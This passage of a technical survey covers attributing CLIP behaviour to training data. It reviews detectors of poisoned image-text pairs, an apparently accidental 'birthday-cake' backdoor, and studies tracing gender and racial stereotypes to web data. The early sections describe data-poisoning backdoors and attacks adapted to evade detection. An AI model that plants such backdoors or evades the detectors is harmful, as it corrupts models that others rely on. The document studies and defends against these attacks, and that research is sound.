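| SLOF | 97–100 | 71–99 |
| DAO | 97–100 | 71–98 |

The first two detectors come from work on supervised classifiers. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags examples with an unusually low training loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that it fails because a pair's loss in CLIP depends on which other pairs are in the batch. This dependence also causes problems for influence functions. Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output, does well on most attacks with the ResNet but fails when the poisoned pairs have accurate captions. The outlier detectors are less reliable with the Vision Transformer, so Huang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on it.

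When faults are rare, precision can be low even when AUC is very high. For one attack at the 0.01% rate, DAO reached an AUC of 99.86%, so on average 0.14% of the clean pairs, or about 3,200, ranked above a poisoned pair. DAO is therefore good for filtering a dataset, where losing some clean pairs does little harm, but someone who wants to identify the 230 poisoned pairs would still have to check a long list.

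Huang and colleagues also removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained from scratch. Before filtering, the nine attacks tested succeeded 67–100% of the time. Afterward, seven succeeded less than 1% of the time, and the other two succeeded 10% and 15% of the time. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most one percentage point. This is good causal evidence that the removed pairs included most of those responsible for the attacks. Scanning the dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. The 15 minutes excludes training the model that supplies the embeddings, which took roughly 100 GPU-hours.

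*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested DAO on nine attacks with 0.5% of the data poisoned. The paper's own detector, CASCADE, starts with the pairs whose captions fit their images worst and then searches for other pairs with similar captions. The table shows averages over the nine attacks, in per cent.

| Detector | AUC | Clean pairs flagged when every poisoned pair is caught |
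|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| DAO | 92.9 | 7.9 |
| CLIP score | 96.1 | 45.8 |

CLIP score ranks most poisoned pairs well, but catching all of them requires discarding nearly half of the clean data. Even with CASCADE, only about 8% of the pairs flagged at full recall would be poisoned. When Chen and colleagues adapted the attacks to evade CASCADE, its false-positive rate at full recall rose to as much as 11.4%.

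Two of the DAO results in this comparison cannot be right. For one attack, DAO catches every poisoned pair in the table while flagging 3.33% of the clean ones, which implies an AUC of at least 96.67%, but the table lists 84.50%. The results for another attack have a smaller contradiction of the same kind, so it is doubtful that DAO ranks below CLIP score on AUC.

### The birthday-cake backdoor

Huang and colleagues then ran DAO on CC3M without poisoning it and looked through the highest-ranked images. Many were placeholders for images that were no longer available, paired with the original captions. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appeared 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset. Two of the planted attacks on the ResNet-50 had succeeded with a third of that share, while the others used 0.07–0.1%.

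To test whether CLIP had learned a backdoor from these pairs, Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image with the birthday-cake caption. Added to ImageNet photographs, the pattern succeeded 92% of the time on their own model. On a ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP-style models, a pattern found the same way succeeded 99% of the time. As a check, they ran the search twice with a caption about a great white shark, and those patterns succeeded only 45% and 13% of the time.

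An accidental backdoor is a plausible explanation for this striking result, but the check is not quite fair because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random values. Any competent model might match a pattern that still looks like a cake to a caption about a cake. In addition, the OpenCLIP model was trained on CC12M, but Huang and colleagues counted the 798 pictures in CC3M. Retraining on CC3M without those pictures and repeating the search from the same starting picture would resolve much of the doubt.

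### Whether influence scores find poison

An outlier detector finds unusual pairs whether or not they affect the model, so the placeholder images rank highly even if they only waste training time. With influence scores, an investigator can start from a known failure, such as a triggered image matched with the wrong caption, and search for the pairs that caused it. In principle this should give better precision, but nobody seems to have published a test of influence scores on a poisoned CLIP model. Huang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues don't include an influence method in their comparisons.

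The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports a test in which poisoned training examples should receive higher scores than clean ones for poisoned test images. Every method passed on MNIST, but on CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, only two versions of TracIn and a method based on the cosine between gradients passed. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports worse results for influence functions, which placed only two of 20 poisoned images among the 190 highest-ranked. Leave-one-out retraining also missed many of them, so a better approximation of the leave-one-out effect would not have solved the problem.

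Other researchers have adapted influence scores for this purpose. GAS, from *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), rescales the scores to find the training examples behind a misclassification. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces abnormal predictions of poisoned models using EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse Hessian in large networks. However, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that GAS and another tracing method, Poison Forensics, performed worse on unbalanced training data. Web data are extremely unbalanced, with far more pictures of some things than others.

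There is some reason to expect gradient-based scores to work on CLIP. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that similar pairs have similar gradients, which add up during training, and that poisoned pairs resemble few clean ones. If the gradients of the poisoned pairs also align with that of a triggered test image, a method like TracIn should rank them highly. A fairly easy direct test would be to train CLIP on poisoned CC3M as Huang and colleagues did, score the pairs with TRAK and ECIF for a single triggered image, and compare recall with DAO's at the same number of flagged pairs.

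### How duplicates hide one another

An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests why leave-one-out scores can miss poisoned examples. The researchers trained classifiers on random subsets of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and found that removing up to half of the data did not change the wrong prediction. The remaining poisoned images kept the backdoor working, so removing any one of them could have little effect.

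A model with one parameter shows how strong this effect can be. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the link between a trigger and a wrong meaning. Suppose $m$ identical poisoned pairs strengthen the link, while the rest of the data pull it back towards zero:

$$\tfrac12\theta^2+m\log(1+e^{-\theta}).$$

Removing all the copies takes $\theta$ to zero, so the total effect of the copies equals the strength of the link.

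| Copies | Strength of the link | Fall when one copy is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0.0079 |

A hundred copies make the link more than eight times as strong as one copy does, but each copy has only a fiftieth of the effect that a lone copy has. An unrelated pair that changes the output by 0.05 would rank above all hundred copies.

CLIP's loss can also mask the influence of duplicates. If two identical pairs share a batch, each acts as a negative example for the other, and the model cannot distinguish it from the correct match. Suppose the model would match one copy with probability 0.9 if the other were absent. The copy's loss then pulls its image and caption together with a weight of 0.1. With both copies present, neither can reach a probability above 0.5, and their combined weight is only 0.105, so the second copy adds almost nothing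 to that step. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 32,768 holds about three poisoned pairs, so this could happen regularly if they are nearly identical.

Scoring the copies as a group helps, although influence functions still underestimate the total. In the example with a hundred copies, their separate effects add up to about 0.79, less than a quarter of the true 3.36. ECIF adds up effects in the same way for a group's positive role. VIF's difference in losses also gives 0.79, because it still divides by the curvature of the full dataset, most of which comes from the copies. Dividing by the curvature of the remaining data alone gives exactly 3.36. The simple sum may still be good enough for ranking, since 0.79 puts the group well above the unrelated pair.

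The difficulty is knowing which pairs belong together. One option is to group them by source. Lin and colleagues used reviews from 307,159 users, having poisoned the reviews of 15, and scored groups of 1,000 users before scoring individuals. With 1,588 trained models, this method found 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false alarms, whereas scoring every user separately found none. *UTrace* (2024) similarly ranks data owners rather than single examples, and was tested on ten attacks on image, malware and text classifiers. For CLIP, one could group pairs by website or by near-identical captions, though an attacker could spread poisoned pairs over many sites and vary the captions.

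TracIn avoids part of the problem because it credits each copy for the training steps that used it. This may be why its variants did well on CoMNIST. TracIn would still need checkpoints from early in training, before the model matches the poisoned pairs so confidently that their gradients almost vanish.

Masking also affects outlier detectors. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, poisoned images became one another's nearest neighbours, and SLOF's AUC fell from nearly 100% to 63%. Raising $k$ from 16 to 256, more than the roughly 205 poisoned images in each batch, restored it to 99.99%. At lower poisoning rates, sampling small batches is enough to separate duplicates. A batch of 2,048 contains, on average, less than one of the 798 cake pictures, which helps explain why DAO could find them.

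### When the pairs are ordinary

The pairs that teach a model a stereotype may all be accurate and have thousands of close neighbours, so an outlier detector would be unlikely to flag them. Finding every planted fault would therefore be weak evidence that a method can trace a stereotype.

When a model's bias comes from an imbalance in its training data, it is unclear what a correct list of responsible pairs would contain. Suppose a dataset has 900 photographs of women nurses and 100 of men, and the imbalance leads the model to associate nursing with women. Deleting any 800 of the 900 photographs of women would balance the numbers. No particular 800 pairs are responsible, so precision and recall are not meaningful here.

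A planted test could corrupt a dataset's proportions instead of its pairs. For example, an experimenter could resample the data so that dogs with red collars appear on beaches far more often than dogs with blue ones, while keeping every caption accurate. The experimenter would know exactly how large the imbalance was. An influence method would then predict how much the association between red collars and beaches weakens when a given group of pairs is left out of training, and the experimenter could check the prediction by retraining without that group.

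## What surveys of web data and released models show about harmful associations

Several research groups have measured imbalances that already exist in web data, rather than ones planted by an experimenter, along with the stereotypes of models trained on similar data. These surveys can cover hundreds of millions of image-text pairs and thousands of words without retraining a model. They provide good evidence that CLIP's *association bias*, a systematic difference in how strongly it links social groups with a concept, follows patterns in its training data, but much less evidence about which pairs caused it.

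### Measuring association bias

One approach is to compare similarities directly. Take a caption $c$, such as "a photo of a nurse", a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men. Write $\bar s_F$ and $\bar s_M$ for the average similarity of each set's images with the caption, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the similarities over both sets together. Girrbach and colleagues use the effect size

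$$d(c)=\frac{\bar s_F-\bar s_M}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose three images of women have similarities of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24 with the nurse caption, and three images of men have 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21. The means differ by 0.03 and the standard deviation of all six values is 0.0222, so $d\approx1.35$.

Retrieval measures rank the images by similarity to the caption and count how many of the top results show each group. Here, the top three images show two women and one man. A group's *skew* is the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the results to its share of the collection. Women make up two-thirds of the results and half of the collection, so their skew is $\log(0.667/0.5)\approx0.29$. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) reports MaxSkew, the largest skew of any group.

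A classification test assigns each image the caption it is most similar to. If all six images have similarity 0.245 with "a photo of a doctor", the model labels two of the three women and one of the three men as nurses. Audits use the same method with demeaning labels such as "criminal" and compare how often each group receives them.

These measures can give conflicting results. If every image's similarity with the nurse caption rose by 0.04, the effect size and the retrieval results would stay the same, but the model would label all six people as nurses, and the difference in labels would disappear. The effect size also doesn't show how large the gap in similarity is, because a gap of 0.003 gives the same $d$ as a gap of 0.03 if the similarities vary a tenth as much.

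Another complication is that photographs of one group may be more similar to captions in general. The tests in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) cancel this effect. They subtract each image's average similarity to unpleasant concepts from its average similarity to pleasant ones, then compare the groups.

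The biases measured also depend on which encoder is tested. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP's image embeddings linked men with careers and women with family, while the clearest biases in its text embeddings concerned race and the association between gender and science.

### From biased words to captions

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, tested the model first and then looked to the data for an explanation. They compiled 374 words in ten categories, such as occupation and criminal justice, turned each word into a caption, and compared it with pictures from FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race. The pictures show little besides faces, so they contain no real evidence of who is a terrorist or a homemaker.

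In an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, "terrorist" was the crime-related word most strongly associated with Middle Eastern faces, with an effect size of 1.05. More than half of the 100 faces closest to "a photo of a homemaker" belonged to Indian women, who make up about one in fourteen FairFace pictures. Of the four models the audit tested, one that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias had the least gender bias but the most racial bias.

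Hamidieh and colleagues then searched the captions of LAION-400M for occupations that CLIP stereotypes, keeping those that also contained a gendered pronoun.

| Word | Captions with a gendered pronoun | Share with a female pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Maid | 6,917 | 72.1% |
| Nurse | 18,742 | 69.0% |
| Assistant | 12,423 | 43.6% |
| Farmer | 11,493 | 32.6% |
| CEO | 11,939 | 25.8% |

The captions mostly lean the same way as the model, so the data are a plausible source of the stereotypes. But Hamidieh and colleagues picked words that CLIP already stereotypes, so the comparison doesn't show whether words with neutral associations have balanced captions. A pronoun may also refer to someone other than the nurse. Pronouns give no information about ethnicity, so the link between homemakers and Indian women remains unexplained. The captions came from LAION-400M, while the OpenCLIP model was trained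 on the larger dataset.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues filled several of these gaps by labelling the people in the images. They ran an object detector, YOLO11, on a copy of LAION-400M with 376 million pairs to draw a box around each detected person. A human annotator checked 200 images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In another 10%, a box surrounded something that was not a person, and in 7.5% the detector missed someone. Girrbach and colleagues dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. About 200 million boxes in 107.5 million images remained.

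The researchers had three multimodal language models label perceived gender in a sample of three million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They selected 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, or two of the three for some "mixed" boxes. They then trained a classifier on most of these boxes and ran it on the whole dataset. For perceived race or ethnicity, they started with images whose captions contained related keywords and kept only boxes on which all three models agreed.

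According to the resulting labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The classifier found no clear sign of race or ethnicity in more than half of the boxes. It labelled about 28% of people as White, roughly four times the share it labelled as Black, the next largest group.

Girrbach and colleagues collected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its usual share. Men's share was 57% higher than usual. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, about three times its usual size, and the share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher. The Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian shares were 13–20% higher, while the White and East Asian shares were both 22% lower.

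Sentiment analysis showed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for images of women. Of all racial and ethnic groups, images of people perceived as Middle Eastern had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%.

A caption can contain a crime word without describing the person in the picture as a criminal. The list includes "arrest", "prosecution", "assassin" and "battery", so it probably also matches captions about lawyers, victims, film characters and people holding car batteries. CLIP could still learn a harmful association from these captions, because its loss rewards matching the words to the face regardless of what the sentence means.

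Girrbach and colleagues also used a multimodal model to write a new description of each person, then searched these descriptions for themes. Weapons and the military were among the themes most associated with Middle Eastern men. This is weaker evidence about CLIP's training, since CLIP wasn't trained on these descriptions and they may reflect the multimodal model's stereotypes.

### The limits of automatic labels

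The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out boxes, but this overstates its accuracy because three other models had already agreed on most of those boxes. In a better check, two people labelled 648 images. The classifier never labelled someone male whom they had labelled female, or the reverse, but it sometimes used cues such as clothing to assign a gender where they had chosen "unclear".

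For race and ethnicity, the classifier's agreement with the two human annotators averaged 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. The classifier is therefore about as consistent as a human annotator, but neither can determine how the people in the pictures identify themselves. The gender labels also leave out non-binary people.

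The choice of classifier can change the results. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran two face classifiers on the same 79,902 faces from the re-released LAION-5B. One classified 57–61% of the faces as male, and the other over 70%. They also gave opposite results on whether Black women were over- or underrepresented. With both classifiers, angry faces were disproportionately male and happy faces disproportionately female, so that result is less likely to be due to one classifier's errors.

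Labelling errors are most harmful when they resemble the bias under study. If a classifier treats a nurse's uniform as a sign that someone is a woman, it will label too many nurses as women. CLIP may have learned the same shortcut, which would make the biases in the data and the model seem to match more closely than they do. This is plausible here because Girrbach and colleagues built their classifier from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. The effect is probably small for clear photographs but could matter more for small or partly hidden figures.

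### How well co-occurrence predicts the model's bias

Girrbach and colleagues next tested whether the model's gender bias follows the data across many words. Their main list had 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each category, they calculated the share of images showing women among those that showed only women or only men. They compared this share with the effect size $d(c)$ in CLIP models trained on the dataset.

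A straight line explained 71% of the variation in effect size when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other image sets. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more. The results for race were inconclusive because the words appeared too rarely with people not perceived as White.

This is much stronger evidence than a match on a few chosen words, and there is a theoretical reason to expect it. If a model could represent any pattern and minimised the contrastive loss perfectly, the score of an image and a caption would be

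$$S(x,y)=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}+\text{constant},$$

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Treating all photographs of women as alike, and all photographs of men as alike, the gap between their scores for "nurse" would be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{woman})}{P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{man})}.$$

Real models have limited capacity and do not reach this ideal, but the ideal explains why counting pairs works as well as it does. It also shows that having equal numbers of men and women in a category does not guarantee a neutral model. If men appear in 55% of a dataset's photographs but half of the nurse photographs, the ideal model still links nursing slightly with women.

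The 71% describes differences between words, not the overall strength of the bias. A model that doubled every gap would fit a straight line just as well as one that halved every gap, so the figure doesn't show whether CLIP amplifies the stereotypes in its data. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "bride", would also improve the fit, even though their associations aren't stereotypes.

The same LAION-400M counts also explained 63–64% of the variation in gender bias in two versions of Stable Diffusion, which had trained on parts of LAION-5B. The two datasets probably contain similar stereotypes. If counts from one dataset can predict the bias of a model trained on another, a good fit is weak evidence that particular pairs caused that bias.

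### How filtering passes on one model's associations

LAION-400M's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the dataset, keeping a pair only if its image and caption had a similarity of at least 0.3. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for designing image-text datasets, uses a similar filter that keeps the top 30% of a raw pool.

*Who's in and who's out* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from the DataComp pool and compared pass rates across different kinds of pairs. Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities passed less often than captions that mentioned other identities. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for the whole pool, so the English share of captions grew from about 36% to about 57%. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries generally passed less often.

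Hong and colleagues also used Amazon's face-analysis software on about 11,000 images that each showed a single face. By its labels, there were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The researchers call this *exclusion amplification*, because the filter removes more of a group that is already underrepresented. The pattern differed for race. Faces that CLIP placed near Black reference faces passed the filter most often, ahead of those near White reference faces, although White was by far the largest group. Faces placed near Asian reference faces passed least often.

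The filter also seems to favour stereotyped combinations. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "valentines" passed more often if they mentioned women.

Suppose a raw pool has 1,000 accurately captioned photographs of nurses, half of them women. As in the earlier example, the filtering model gives the women an average similarity of 0.26 and the men 0.23. If the similarities in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.243 keeps about 80% of the women and 26% of the men. Three quarters of the nurse photographs used to train the next model then show women. Hong and colleagues measured much smaller differences for faces, with men passing the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than women.

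Hong and colleagues caution that the filter may be responding to caption quality rather than to the groups themselves, since pictures of some groups may come from websites with better captions. They did not train models on the filtered and unfiltered data to compare the models' biases.

Ghate and colleagues provide indirect evidence that filtering affects the trained model. They tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the choice of dataset was the best predictor of bias, while architecture made little difference. Models trained on datasets filtered to improve performance tended to be more biased, especially if a neural network did the filtering. But the tests include associations such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, so a higher score partly reflects harmless human associations. The datasets also differ in many ways besides filtering. Other curation steps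 may matter too. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) reports that changing how near-duplicates are removed from LAION-400M improved fairness measures in the resulting models.

### Hateful captions in larger datasets

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, ran a hate-speech classifier on samples of captions from LAION-400M and LAION-2B. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B captions as hateful, targeted or aggressive. The second rate is 15% higher, but they report an increase of about 12%, a conservative figure that compares the top of the LAION-400M confidence interval with the bottom of the LAION-2B one. If these rates hold for the full datasets, the number of flagged captions rises from about 1.2 million to 8 million, mostly because LAION-2B is almost six times as large.

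The classifier makes mistakes. For example, it scored a joke about burning a man's trousers above the threshold. LAION-2B is also larger and used a lower CLIP threshold (0.28 instead of 0.3), so its higher rate could come from the lower threshold or from the additional websites. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2023) also found that filtering out unsafe images still leaves harmful captions in the dataset.

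### "Criminal" labels in larger datasets

The 2023 audit also tested models on 597 faces from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had chosen their own race and gender labels and all wore the same grey T-shirt. The models assigned each face either "human being" or one of seven labels from Radford and colleagues' bias test, including "gorilla", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The largest model, ViT-L-14, labelled 14.0% of Black men "criminal" when trained on LAION-400M and 77.4% when trained on LAION-2B.

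*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models and found the opposite trend in the smaller ones. The table gives the percentage of men the models labelled "criminal". The LAION-400M figures appear to average two checkpoints, which would explain why the table gives 12% where the first study reported 14.0%.

| Model | Training data | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
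|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | LAION-400M | 99 | 98 | 89 | 89 |
| ViT-B-32 | LAION-2B | 80 | 51 | 33 | 10 |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-400M | 89 | 84 | 63 | 42 |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 49 | 38 | 27 | 10 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-400M | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 77 | 71 | 61 | 29 |

Gaps between groups can grow even when overall rates fall. The ViT-B-32 model trained on the larger dataset labeled men in every group "criminal" less often than the one trained on the smaller dataset, but the gap between Black and White men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points. Reporting only the rate for Black men would make this look like an improvement.

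In ViT-L-14, much of the increase for men came from a switch between two demeaning labels. For Black men, the share labelled "criminal" rose by 63 points while the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by 65, so the total for the two labels hardly changed. The share labelled "human being" fell by 56 points for White women and 41 for Latina women.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or prompts could easily reverse the results, and that batch size and training length probably affected them. The comparison is good evidence that these released models behave very differently, but it cannot isolate the effect of a larger dataset.

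Later studies partly support the concern about scale. *Size ≠ Fairness* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) found more bias in OpenCLIP models trained on 2 billion LAION pairs than in those trained on 400 million. A larger encoder reduced gender skew in OpenAI's models but increased both gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP's. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on larger datasets more closely reproduce the biases people show when they infer traits from faces.

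*DataComp* reports that its models classified at most 0.1% of faces in any subgroup as non-human. This is consistent with the LAION results, because the OpenCLIP models in the 2024 audit also gave the animal labels scores close to zero. Their harmful errors mostly involved assigning crime-related labels.

### What co-occurrence leaves out

The three models in the table that were trained on LAION-400M had essentially the same co-occurrences in their training data, yet they labelled 99%, 89% and 12% of Black men as criminals. Co-occurrence counts cannot explain that difference, so architecture, training settings or chance must have contributed. Ghate and colleagues' finding that architecture matters little can still hold for average associations, because a small difference between models can change the label when two captions are almost equally similar to an image.

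Girrbach and colleagues note that a word may become associated with a group through other words that often appear with it, and that counting how often the word and the group appear together does not capture this. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias (2025)* found some of the strongest gender and racial skews in languages with few captions, possibly because the models carried over stereotypes from languages with more data.

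A count also gives every image-caption pair the same weight, whether the photograph is unique or one of a hundred copies, and whether the model matched the pair easily or kept getting it wrong. For example, LAION-400M has about 12,900 captions that contain "nurse" and a female pronoun, and each adds one to the total.

Pairs that don't mention nurses may affect the association between nurses and women. In the ideal model described above, $P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{man})$ is the number of nurse photographs showing men divided by the number of photographs of men. Doubling the number of photographs of men by adding footballers and politicians would halve this probability without changing any nurse photograph. The gap in scores between women and men would widen by $\log 2$, or about 0.007 in cosine similarity at $\tau=0.01$. During training, the new photographs would act as negatives for the nurse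 captions, but a search for captions containing "nurse" would miss them.

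## Tracing a measured stereotype to training examples

An influence function could estimate how much each training pair contributed to a stereotype, which co-occurrence counts cannot show. Researchers have made such estimates for word embeddings and checked them by retraining. For CLIP, most of the evidence comes from experiments that change the proportions of the training data.

### Influence on a bias test for word embeddings

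A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated how removing documents from the training text would change a stereotype in the embedding. They measured the stereotype with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Let $g(c)$ be a word's average cosine similarity to male words minus its average similarity to female words. For a set $S$ of science words and a set $T$ of arts words, the score is

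$$B=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{s\in S}\,g(s)-\operatorname{mean}_{t\in T}\,g(t)}{\operatorname{std}_{c\in S\cup T}\,g(c)}.$$

A positive score means that the science words lean more male than the arts words.

The embedding method, GloVe, counts how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. It then fits word vectors $w_i$, context vectors $u_j$ and two sets of offsets to these counts $X_{ij}$ by minimising

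$$\sum_{i,j} h(X_{ij})\big(w_i^\top u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where $h$ gives frequent combinations more weight. A document adds to the counts, which sit inside a logarithm, so this loss has no separate term for each document. Brunet and colleagues therefore subtract the document's counts and compare the gradients before and after. If $L_i$ is the part of the loss for word $i$, $H_i$ its Hessian and $\tilde X$ the reduced counts, the word's vector should change by

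$$\tilde w_i-w_i\approx H_i^{-1}\,\nabla\big[L_i(X)-L_i(\tilde X)\big].$$

VIF later applied the same kind of finite difference to coupled losses in general. Brunet and colleagues also treat the context vectors and offsets as fixed, so they need only a small Hessian for each word, which is 200 by 200 for their larger dataset.

That dataset contained 20 years of *New York Times* articles. Removing one article changes the WEAT score by less than the random variation between training runs, so Brunet and colleagues removed sets of articles and retrained with several seeds. They repeated this on Simple English Wikipedia and with a second, harmless association. Predicted and actual scores agreed closely for all four combinations of dataset and association ($r^2\geq0.985$). Removing the 1,000 *Times* articles that contributed most to the link between men and science, 0.07% of the total, reversed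 the stereotype.

Co-occurrence counts were much worse than the influence method at finding these documents. Scores computed from the counts explained about 73% of the variation in GloVe's scores across random sets of words, close to the 71% that Girrbach and colleagues found for CLIP. Yet removing the ten Wikipedia documents ranked highest by the counts lowered the WEAT score by only 4%, while removing the influence method's top ten lowered it by 40%. Some of the most influential *Times* articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms. Counts may therefore predict a model's stereotypes well but still do poorly at identifying which examples to remove.

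The 0.07% figure partly reflects a weakness in WEAT, which averages over only a few words. The vectors of rare words change easily, and many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. Still, removing the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the total, also lowered the score of word2vec, a different embedding method, from 1.35 to 0.11. The close correlations are good evidence that the method works for groups of documents, but they do not show that it ranks individual documents correctly.

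### Testing one quantity after training on another

Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2020), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, extended the approach beyond GloVe. Their formula takes a training loss $L$ and any differentiable test $L'$:

$$\mathcal I(z,L')=-\nabla L'(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The Hessian and the example's gradient come from the training loss, and only the first gradient comes from the bias test. This is Koh and Liang's formula with the bias test as the model output function, so the main contribution is the evidence that the formula works when the test loss differs from the training loss.

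Silva and colleagues first trained a clustering model on synthetic data, without using labels, and tested it with a classification loss. They then retrained it repeatedly, leaving out one data point each time. Predicted and actual influences correlated above 0.8 for about 65% of points, compared with 58% when training and testing used the same loss.

They then trained word2vec on sentences from Wikipedia edits and used the size of the WEAT score as $L'$. They ranked the sentences and took gradient steps to undo training on those that amplified a bias and reinforce training on those that reduced it. The score linking men with careers fell from 0.48 to 0.01, and the one linking race with pleasantness fell from 0.53 to 0.02. This shows that the sentences can change the bias, but not that they caused it. Enough steps in a direction that lowers the score could remove the bias even if the sentences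 had contributed little to it during training. Retraining without those sentences would better test whether they caused it.

Two of the most influential sentences for the race test defined Islamophobia and Jewish self-hatred. Neither contained any of the test's names or pleasant words, so a keyword search for those terms would have missed both. Silva and colleagues found that African-American names were twice as similar to religious terms as European-American names were (0.12 against 0.06), so a sentence linking religion with hatred could affect those names indirectly.

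### A stereotype score for CLIP

Applying this to CLIP requires an output that measures the stereotype and a gradient that covers both of a pair's roles. Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *They're All Doctors*, provide a suitable output. For an occupation caption $c$, a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men, they use the difference in average similarity:

$$f_c(\theta)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}u_x^\top v_c-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}u_x^\top v_c.$$

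This is the effect size from the previous section without the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were included, a pair could get a high score just by making the similarities more or less spread out. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the bias measured in CLIP varies between subsets of the test images, so the attribution is worth repeating with several sets of test images.

Let $\Delta_n$ be the fall in the training loss when pair $n$ leaves its batches, including the effect on other pairs. VIF's estimate of the resulting change in the parameters then gives the score

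$$A_n=-\nabla f_c(\hat\theta)^\top H_{\mathcal L}^{-1}\,\nabla\Delta_n(\hat\theta).$$

If $A_n$ is positive, the pair strengthened the association, and removing it should lower $f_c$ by about $A_n$. The pair's own two matching terms in $\Delta_n$ give the contribution from its role as a positive example, and the falls in the other pairs' losses give the contribution from its role as a negative example.

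### An invented example

Suppose that in the earlier three-pair batch, with the same scores, pair 1 is a photograph of a woman captioned "a nurse", pair 2 a dog captioned "a dog", and pair 3 a man captioned "a surgeon". Let $v=H_{\mathcal L}^{-1}\nabla f_c$ be the direction in parameter space that the formula uses for the nurse caption. Suppose also that moving one unit along $v$ raises the woman's score with "a nurse" by 1, lowers the man's score with "a nurse" by 1, and changes no other score. The attribution scores are then as follows.

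| Pair | From the positive role | From the negative role | Total $A_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, "a nurse" | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.11 |
| Dog, "a dog" | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Man, "a surgeon" | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.01 |

The nurse pair strengthens the stereotype mostly as a positive, because training pulls the woman's photograph and the nurse caption together. The surgeon pair strengthens it almost as much, although it mentions neither women nor nursing. The man's photograph is a plausible wrong answer for "a nurse", so training pushes that caption away from him. The surgeon caption is also a wrong answer for the woman's photograph, so training pulls her photograph harder towards "a nurse". A method that uses only each pair's own matching terms would give the surgeon pair 0.26, less than a third of the nurse pair's 0.85.

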